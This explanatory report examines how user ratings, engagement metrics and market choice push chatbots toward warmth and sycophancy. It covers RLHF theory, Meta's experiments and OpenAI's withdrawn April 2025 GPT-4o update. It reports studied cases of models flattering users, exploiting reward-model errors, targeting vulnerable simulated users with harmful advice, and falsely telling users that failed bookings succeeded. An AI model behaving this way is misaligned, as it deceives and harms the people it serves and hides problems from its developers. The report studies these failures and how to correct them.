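# User and Market Preference as Selection Pressure on Chatbot Behavior

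## What does it mean to say that users select a chatbot's behavior?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta AI, run on large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Nobody writes the replies in advance. Developers shape a model's behavior by training it, and much of that training uses records of which replies people liked. They also watch how users react to a new version before deciding whether to keep it.

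User preference acts as a selection pressure, which is anything that makes systems with a trait more likely to survive, be copied or be used than systems without it. The trait that causes most concern here is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Flattery is the most obvious form, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI wrote after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, also lists validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

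### From training to retirement

Development starts with pretraining. The developer has a network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The resulting base model can continue a rude forum post as readily as a kind letter, so it can already produce most of the tones a chatbot might later adopt. The rest of development is called post-training. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, describes it as promoting responses in which the assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppressing ineffective or harmful ones.

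OpenAI's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. To get the scores, developers collect preference data, which show which of two or more responses people chose or how they rated a response. Human raters can't score responses fast enough for a training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on preference data or user behavior to predict how well people will receive a response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a chatbot to produce responses that a reward model scores highly.

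Developers usually combine several scores. OpenAI scores answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and on whether users like them. The relative weight of these scores shapes the chatbot's behavior.

A candidate model then goes through offline tests, which involve no live users. OpenAI runs it on math and coding problems, checks its chat performance and personality, and has experienced staff talk with it at length to see how it feels to use. Safety evaluations can block a launch. If the candidate still looks like an improvement, the company runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compares the versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

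Those patterns are usually engagement, meaning how much people use a product, and retention, meaning the share of them who return after a given number of days. Definitions vary. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta developed a model for the user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, divides engagement into breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. If people with the new version engaged in 22% of the periods on average and people with the old one in 20%, breadth rose by 10%. A new version can raise breadth alone by bringing back more people for short chats, or depth alone by getting a few people to chat for much longer.

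A chatbot's behavior can change after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A developer can also change a chatbot's tone without retraining the model by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. A model may remain available after it is retired from a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 but kept it available through its API, which lets outside software use its models.

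The steps form a loop because conversations with one version supply data for the next. Nie and colleagues repeated this loop fifteen times. After each release, they sampled user conversations, had annotators compare responses, retrained the reward models, trained a new chat model and tested it against the current one. Each model in the test typically received 10% of traffic for a week. A lineage is a series of models, each built on or informed by the last.

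### Responses, variants and products

A slightly warmer tone is a good running example because the change is small and sounds harmless. When a user writes that their day is going badly, the model can give the same advice in a neutral tone or a slightly friendlier one.

During training, preference acts on responses. Suppose raters pick the warmer of two replies 55% of the time. The usual reward model, called Bradley-Terry, gives the probability that one response beats another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. A 55% win rate gives a d of about 0.2. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot toward the higher score, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the warmer reply by e^(d/β). With β at 1, a model that started at even odds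 would give the warmer reply 55% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, it would do so about 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model, even when few raters feel strongly about it.

Something close to user selection happened at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would put a heart emoji on a reply. They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, defined as being active on days 8 to 14 after first use. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, so cheerful replies may not have brought anyone back. The researchers then trained three models that differed only in the weight on the heart score (0, 0.1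 or 0.3), with fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. They set out to collect more hearts, and along with them they got a more "positive and bubbly" tone, which was the most visible effect of the added weight. Length barely changed.

User preference acts again when the developer chooses which model to release. Han and colleagues tested the three candidate models with live users. Users gave hearts to about one in a thousand of the baseline model's replies. With a million prompts in each arm, the baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts, the middle variant 1,100, and the variant with the heaviest weight 1,280. A hundred extra hearts in a million replies were enough for a statistically significant difference, so a live test can detect preferences far too weak for any single user to notice.

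Warmth could spread at this level even if no one had trained for it. A variant might be warmer as a side effect of new data and win its A/B test for that reason. The test may not be necessary, because the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live hearts across ten earlier model versions, none of them optimized for hearts. Han and colleagues propose using the score to screen releases, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that the score alone mainly captures positive tone.

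Such choices can add up over successive versions of a chatbot. Across the fifteen versions that Nie and colleagues built, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. The main reward in their system came from trained annotators, and users' signals were secondary, so the rise shouldn't all be credited to users.

Users also select behavior by choosing between products. Suppose two rival chatbots are never updated. The warmer one starts with 10% of all use, and each month its use grows by a factor 2% larger than its rival's. After three years it has about 18%. The average conversation has become warmer, though neither chatbot has changed, because usage share, the fraction of all chatbot use that goes to a given model, has shifted toward the warmer one. This shift affects later models only if usage share influences what developers build next, for instance through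 revenue, data, or rivals copying whatever seems to be winning.

GPT-4o's last year is an intermediate case between a developer choosing a variant and a market choosing a product. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT and then restored it because, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro, some paying users needed more time to move and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth". When OpenAI announced the final retirement in January 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users still protested, partly because the successor struck them as cold. The episode shows how a trait can outlast the model that made it popular, but it is weak evidence about competition between firms because all these users were choosing among one company's models.

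Warmth may also bring other traits with it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions, signaling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They fine-tuned five models on replies that they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and they were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Fine-tuning three of the models on coldly worded replies had no comparable effect, which suggests that the warmth was responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. The warm versions' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not drop. A developer who favored the warmer variant could therefore end up with added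 sycophancy that no user had asked for, and ordinary offline tests might not reveal it.

### What would make this natural selection

Breeders, editors and shoppers all select things, and in most cases nobody calls the result evolution. The usual test for whether a process counts as natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

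1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Differential fitness: different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: fitness is heritable, so that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin stressed that this requires few assumptions. Inheritance need not involve genes, and he names cultural inheritance as one kind that would work. Resources need not be scarce either. If two bacterial strains have more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still takes over. By the same reasoning, selection can act on chatbots even if they aren't competing for a fixed number of users.

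Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out what the conditions for natural selection would require of language models. He treats whole trained models and their lineages as the individuals. He calls training within a single run "developmental optimisation", which is closer to the growth of one organism than to the evolution of a population. On this view, natural selection does not operate at the level of responses, although that level produces the differences that selection among models could act on.

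For a warm tone, variation is the easy condition to meet, since it requires only that chatbots on offer at the same time differ in warmth. Heredity would require that warm models tend to have warm successors. Dalla Riva lists several channels for it, including weights, training recipes and datasets that pass from one model to the next, and distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one. Tone is a doubtful case of heredity, though, because a developer can reverse it overnight with a new system prompt. Differential fitness would require that warmer models stay in service longer, or more often become the basis of new models, at least partly because of their warmth. If a model survives because it is cheap to run and happens to be warm, that is not selection for warmth. Dalla Riva proves only that models form a Darwinian population if descendants inherit,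 lineages vary, and success in use raises the chance of being copied, and whether tone meets these conditions is an empirical question.

Lewontin's conditions can hold at several levels at once, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. He describes a fungus in which a mutant particle outbreeds the normal kind inside the cell, while cells that contain only the mutant die. Meta's twelfth version shows a similar conflict between selection among responses and selection among variants. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons. That rate was well above the usual range, yet in the live test breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they kept the rate below 65% for later versions.

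*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares Darwinian evolution, where each lineage's behavior is fixed and only the proportions change, with Lamarckian evolution, where individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In the paper's model, Darwinian evolution can take arbitrarily long if the favored type is rare at the start, and learning removes this dependence on initial rarity. Unlike ordinary biological evolution, OpenAI's use of feedback about GPT-4o in designing its successors looks Lamarckian. The company did not have to wait for a warm model to outcompete the others, because it could build warmth into the next one.

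### Two readings of the same cases

The evidence in the rest of this report comes mainly from three cases: flattery that models learned from approval ratings, models that developers tuned for votes on public leaderboards, and companion apps that developers tuned to keep people talking. These cases can be read in two ways.

The cases are evidence for the argument that when many AI systems compete, differences in which ones survive and are copied will shape their traits, whatever any one developer intends. This is a population-level selection argument.

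Or the cases are product optimization: a developer deliberately changed its own product to score better on a measure it had chosen.

In the better-known version of the selection argument, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks predicts selfish and power-seeking AI. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection by people who can plan ahead is closer to domestication. Whether users select a chatbot's behavior is also a question for a trait as mild as warmth, and it is hard to settle by looking at chatbots alone. Suppose two products each have half of all use and score 4 and 6 on a scale of warmth, so the average user meets a warmth of 5. If use shifts to 40% and 60%, the average rises to 5.2. It also rises to 5.2 if use stays the same and each developer makes its product warmer by 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires records of usage share and of each model's behavior over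 time. Even those records would not show whether a developer made its product warmer for fear of losing users to a warmer rival.

Whether one firm can fix the problem by making better choices depends on which reading is right. In the trial by Han and colleagues, the helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the lower weight on hearts and by 16% with the higher one. If product optimization is the whole explanation, a company that dislikes the result can lower the weight, change the measure or refuse the release, and its chatbot will improve whatever other firms do. But firms won't necessarily choose well. Lo and Zhao show that when the measure is wrong, a more extensive search only speeds up convergence on the wrong behavior, even without competitors.

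If the population-level argument holds, the same company could lower the weight and lose users to a warmer rival. Its chatbot would be better, but fewer people would use it. Other developers would copy the rival, and the average conversation might end up as warm as before. A remedy would then have to change which behavior is profitable across the market, through common standards, regulation, or a change in what users reward.

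## How does training on human approval produce flattery?

A chatbot can learn to flatter even if no rater wants it to. Training turns people's choices between replies into scores and then pushes the model toward higher scores, so a slight lean toward flattery in those choices can be enough. The mathematics of this step is fairly well settled, but it is less clear what people reward. Recent evidence has weakened the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models learn it from them.

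### From choices to scores

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user has signaled. In an example from the paper, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. One reply tells them they are basically right, and another explains that muscle cannot turn into fat.

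A rater picks one of two replies, and the developer collects thousands of such choices. The developer then adjusts the reward model's weights to make those choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. The formula converts the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. If it describes the raters well and there is plenty of data, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds of that preference. For example, if raters prefer one reply 55% of the time, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

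Only the differences between scores matter, since adding five points to every score changes no prediction. The score also doesn't show why a rater preferred a reply. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might choose the wrong answer about muscle because it feels more supportive, even if the rater knows better, or because the rater shares the misconception. Shared misconceptions should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, so the researchers conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent raters.

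### From scores to behavior

In RLHF the developer then trains the chatbot to maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model.

The divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is calculated by dividing the probability of each of the trained model's replies by its probability at the start of training, taking the logarithm, and averaging over replies. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human approval, and a chatbot trained too hard to raise its score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors, as Meta's twelfth version did.

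This problem has an exact solution, and the earlier rule for the odds of a warmer reply is a special case of it. For each prompt, the best policy gives every reply the probability

starting probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as β ln Z minus β times the divergence between the trained model and this reweighted distribution. The first part is fixed, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the two match. So the optimum contains no kind of reply that the starting model could not already give. Training only makes some replies more common and others rarer.

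It also follows that any trait correlated with reward becomes more common. Treat 1/β as the amount of optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues, who write β for what is 1/β here, prove that as the pressure grows, the average of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward among the model's current replies. The proof takes one line of calculus: differentiate the reweighted average, and what comes out is the average of trait times reward, minus the average trait times the average reward, which is the definition of covariance. (Evolutionary biologists use a close relative, the Price equation, with fitness in place of reward.)

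For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward, where p is the share of replies with the trait. In an invented example, 30% of a model's replies flatter the user before training. Raters favor flattery 55 to 45, so every flattering reply scores about 0.2 above every plain one. Flattery initially grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about four percentage points per unit of 1/β. It grows fastest when half of the replies flatter, and slows as plain replies become rare.

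| Penalty weight β | Pressure 1/β | Share of replies that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 96% |

The rows differ only in the penalty; the raters and the reward model are the same. At β = 0.1, flattery is the normal reply. The result also depends on how often the model flattered at first. If only 1% of replies had flattered initially, the share at β = 0.1 would be about 7%, so a model that almost never flatters before this stage is fairly well protected.

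The values of β in the table shouldn't be read as typical of commercial systems. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Real training also only approximates the optimum. Still, the penalty offers no particular protection against flattery. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the model moves, not in which direction.

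This calculation does not include rival firms, so a monopolist that trained on the same ratings with the same β would get the same flattery. At the level of single replies, the mechanism is therefore product optimization, because the developer chooses what to measure and how strongly to optimize for it, even if it does not foresee the result.

### Why a majority for flattery may not be enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that flattery does not necessarily rise when raters prefer it more often than not, because scores depend on how lopsided the choices are as well as on which reply wins. Suppose nine in ten flattering replies are tactful and beat plain replies 60% of the time, while one in ten is so gushing that it loses 99% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average score is about 0.09 below that of plain replies, because a near-certain loss lowers a score much more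 than a narrow win raises it.

Only very gentle training, with β above about 10, would therefore make flattery slightly rarer. Stronger training removes the gushing replies and favors tactful flattery, so at β = 1 a model that started with 30% flattery ends with about 37%. Raters who punish blatant flattery may end up with a model that flatters more skillfully. The opposite can happen when most corrections are dull but a few are excellent. Weak training can then favor agreement, while strong training favors the excellent corrections.

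Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models trained on human choices score agreement with a user above correction. They used factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The largest of the three reward models did no better than the smallest.

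The researchers then tested whether this preference for agreement predicted behavior. They sampled several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which applies optimization pressure without retraining. Sampling more replies made the chosen reply more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and more truthful on the others. A model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

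The experiment supports the theory's prediction about direction, but its estimate of how common the problem is deserves less trust. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the agreeing and correcting replies, so the agreeing ones may also have sounded more confident or encouraging, and the researchers did not control for this. The reward models were small by commercial standards. The scores also favored correction on most prompts, where the same training would have reduced sycophancy.

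### What raters reward

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022) used language models to write many test questions and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer. The users in these questions mostly stated their views outright. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more ordinary requests. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

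Sharma and colleagues then examined human ratings as a possible cause. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model built on these features predicted raters' choices about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

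When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select replies and for training, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The replies selected with it were less truthful than those selected with a variant that the researchers had prompted to favor truth. Using the reward model therefore sacrificed some truthfulness, though flattery was only one of the things it scored highly.

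When Sharma and colleagues analyzed the ratings, they counted agreement with a user's beliefs the same way whether or not the user was right, although agreeing with a user who is right is helpful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 14, 2026) made the distinction between valid and invalid user claims central. The study comes from Meta, which trains chatbots and so has an interest in how much blame falls on human feedback. The researchers used an AI grader on 41,783 examples from HH-RLHF, from Chatbot Arena (a public site where visitors compare two models' replies and vote), and from Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The grader judged whether each claim the user made was valid, then placed each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The margin in the table below is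 the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
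| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement in all three datasets, but only modestly, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the view that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. In the main exception, Chatbot Arena visitors who made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, for instance in a one-sided account of a quarrel, preferred the more agreeable reply by a large margin of 23.4 points. Visitors who seemed open to criticism preferred the less agreeable reply to their invalid claims by 3.5 points.

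The differences between datasets fit the conjecture that people are worse judges of replies to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own questions, and HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. But the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the mix of valid and invalid claims, so this evidence is only suggestive. The grading is also noisy. Every overall margin stayed positive with two other AI graders, but the three graders agreed only moderately on which replies were inappropriate.

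### Why a weak preference can still matter

A margin of a few points can matter because many pairs are ties, and reward models learn about flattery from the pairs in which the replies differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recorded whether each reply agreed inappropriately, meaning that it failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred reply had this fault in 10.9% of pairs, and only the rejected reply had it in 8.8%. Among the pairs in which just one reply had the fault, that reply therefore won 55% of the time, the same rate as in the invented example. The faulty reply won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and half the time in Community Alignment, where training would have no preference for it to amplify.

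The covariance does not depend on why the faulty replies win. If they win because they are friendlier or better written, agreement will rise along with those qualities, much as Ibrahim and colleagues saw sycophancy rise with warmth. This could also happen across topics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model a general link between agreement and reward. They examined the ratings but did not train a model on them, so it is not yet known whether this happens.

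In a second experiment, the researchers did train models, using AI judges in place of human raters. Many developers now use such judges, which score replies against a written rubric. From a catalogue of 3,602 values found in AI conversations, the researchers picked 20 likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness. They asked a language model to write rubrics for these values without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

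After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than their counterparts (39.9% against 36.9%). The gap grew with training, as the theory predicts, from 0.3 points after ten steps to 1.7 after 500. The effect is small given that the values were chosen to produce it, and among rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. Ordinary training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, only two points below the models trained to emphasize the values. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who describes kindness carelessly can train flattery into a model without asking any user what they like.

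### When the model can tell users apart

The reweighting formula applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt often reveals much about the person who wrote it. Many assistants now place a stored profile of the user before each question. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing an invented user, followed directly by a message from that user that invited unwarranted agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A profile of another person had little effect, and a long run of unrelated science and coding questions lowered the rate slightly.

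All 14 models agreed more with the matching profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, agreement rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. This spread suggests that developers have considerable control over the trait, whatever raters prefer. The invented users showed their preferences more openly than real people do, so the effect in daily use is probably smaller. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show where the tendency came from.

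Training on users' own feedback could tailor flattery much more closely to individual users. Suppose 2% of users reward a chatbot for encouraging a bad habit and the other 98% punish it equally hard. If nothing in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, the average reward for encouragement is strongly negative, and training removes the behavior for everyone. If their messages do differ, the policy that earns the most reward encourages the 2% and gives everyone else sound advice. Paid raters pose less of this danger because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters share.

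Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and they repeated this until ratings stopped rising. Their training method learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the reweighting formula doesn't describe it exactly, but they found similar results with another method in preliminary tests.

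The conversations covered four situations. Some users sought a therapist's support for something harmful, such as drug use, and some asked political questions. Others wanted advice on whether to try something risky, or help with a booking that a software error would cause to fail. When every simulated user could be won over by bad behavior, the chatbot learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged the drug use, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks when giving advice. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, which earned good ratings because the users could not see the error message.

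For the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most of the users sensible. The rest had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their plans. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while treating the others properly. In one example, two users described nearly the same situation and differed only in character, but the chatbot gave good advice to the independent user and bad advice to the dependent one. The chatbot also learned to target these users when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, as long as something else set the groups apart.

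Harm this narrow is hard to find. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who looked only at averages would see better ratings and no sign of harm.

The study shows that training can discover such a strategy. It can't show how many real users would reward that strategy, because the researchers wrote the susceptible users' behavior into the simulation, and they concede that the advice scenario was unrealistic. They also repeated the basic experiment with Google's Gemma-2 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior again rose sharply. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024) for evidence from real people. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions. This is a much milder form of gaming raters, and it supports the general worry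 but doesn't show that models target a vulnerable few. Companies do train on users' reactions, as Meta did with heart emojis and OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings before it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

### Correcting the reward

If flattery comes from a tilt in the reward, a developer can try to remove the tilt. In the invented example, subtracting 0.2 from the score of every flattering reply would hold flattery at 30% for any β. Shapira and colleagues derive a general version of this correction. Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, they find the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, and show that a penalty on agreement produces it. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so a developer needs a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them during training. A model trained to score well may learn to exploit the detector's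 mistakes.

Mohsin and colleagues split the reward into five parts instead of using a single score. One part rewards the model for giving the same answer whether or not the user claims authority, and another rewards it for following the evidence in the prompt. They trained five models this way on questions with varying pressure and opposing evidence. On Sharma and colleagues' tests, the training reduced sycophancy in response to users' wrong suggestions by up to 17 points, even though it had not included suggestions of that kind.

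Williams and colleagues had less success. Adding conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved scores on the standard tests. They also had another AI model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, and in the booking scenario it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of traveling instead, for example asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

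## What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update is the best-documented case of user approval changing a commercial chatbot, because OpenAI published two explanations within a week of withdrawing it and the *New York Times* later interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees.

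### How the update came to flatter

OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them into one model, and then evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

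OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The company called this an early assessment. It did not give the weights of the reward signals or describe a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed.

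An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless individually can do this. Suppose a model flatters in 30% of its replies before reinforcement learning, and the combined reward scores a flattering reply 0.1 below a plain one. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, training cuts flattery to 14%. The engineers then consider three changes, each of which would raise the score of flattering replies by 0.05. With any one of them, flattery after training is 21%, still well below the original 30%. With all three, it is 41%. A team that tested each change separately would see training reduce flattery every time.

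Up to this point, user preference was acting on responses. The step was product optimization because OpenAI chose the new signal and its weight.

### Why OpenAI launched it

The finished model did well in offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

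None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. So OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good metrics. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

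Here user preference selected among model variants, and OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on training because both favored the same kind of behavior. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. Meta's live test, by contrast, exposed the problem with its twelfth version because people wrote less to it, even though the reward model had rated it highly.

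OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It had expected a subtle change and did not prepare an announcement, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". By April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which immediately reduced much of the flattery. On April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

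It is unclear why the public disliked a model that users in the A/B test had liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two explanations, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy a compliment at first but find repeated compliments annoying. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, who may differ from the average person in a test. And people who posted their conversations could see that ChatGPT was giving other users the same extravagant praise, which a user in an A/B test had no way to notice. OpenAI has not published data that would distinguish between these possible reasons.

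Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions users leaving for another chatbot. OpenAI withdrew the update within three days in response to complaints and its own monitoring, so the withdrawal is weak evidence of how the market would have responded to a flattering model left in place.

### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives a fuller account of the decision. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

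Engineers reportedly made many candidate versions of the April update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow these to a handful, which they gave to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI did not mention competing variants or return visits in its own accounts, except to list "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures. But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, according to the investigation, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure.

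If the four employees are right, OpenAI's first explanation is incomplete. The company blamed short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But HH also did better on return visits, at least over the length of an A/B test, so considering them would have strengthened the case for launching HH. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but a count of returning users doesn't separate programmers who come back for help with code from people who come back for praise.

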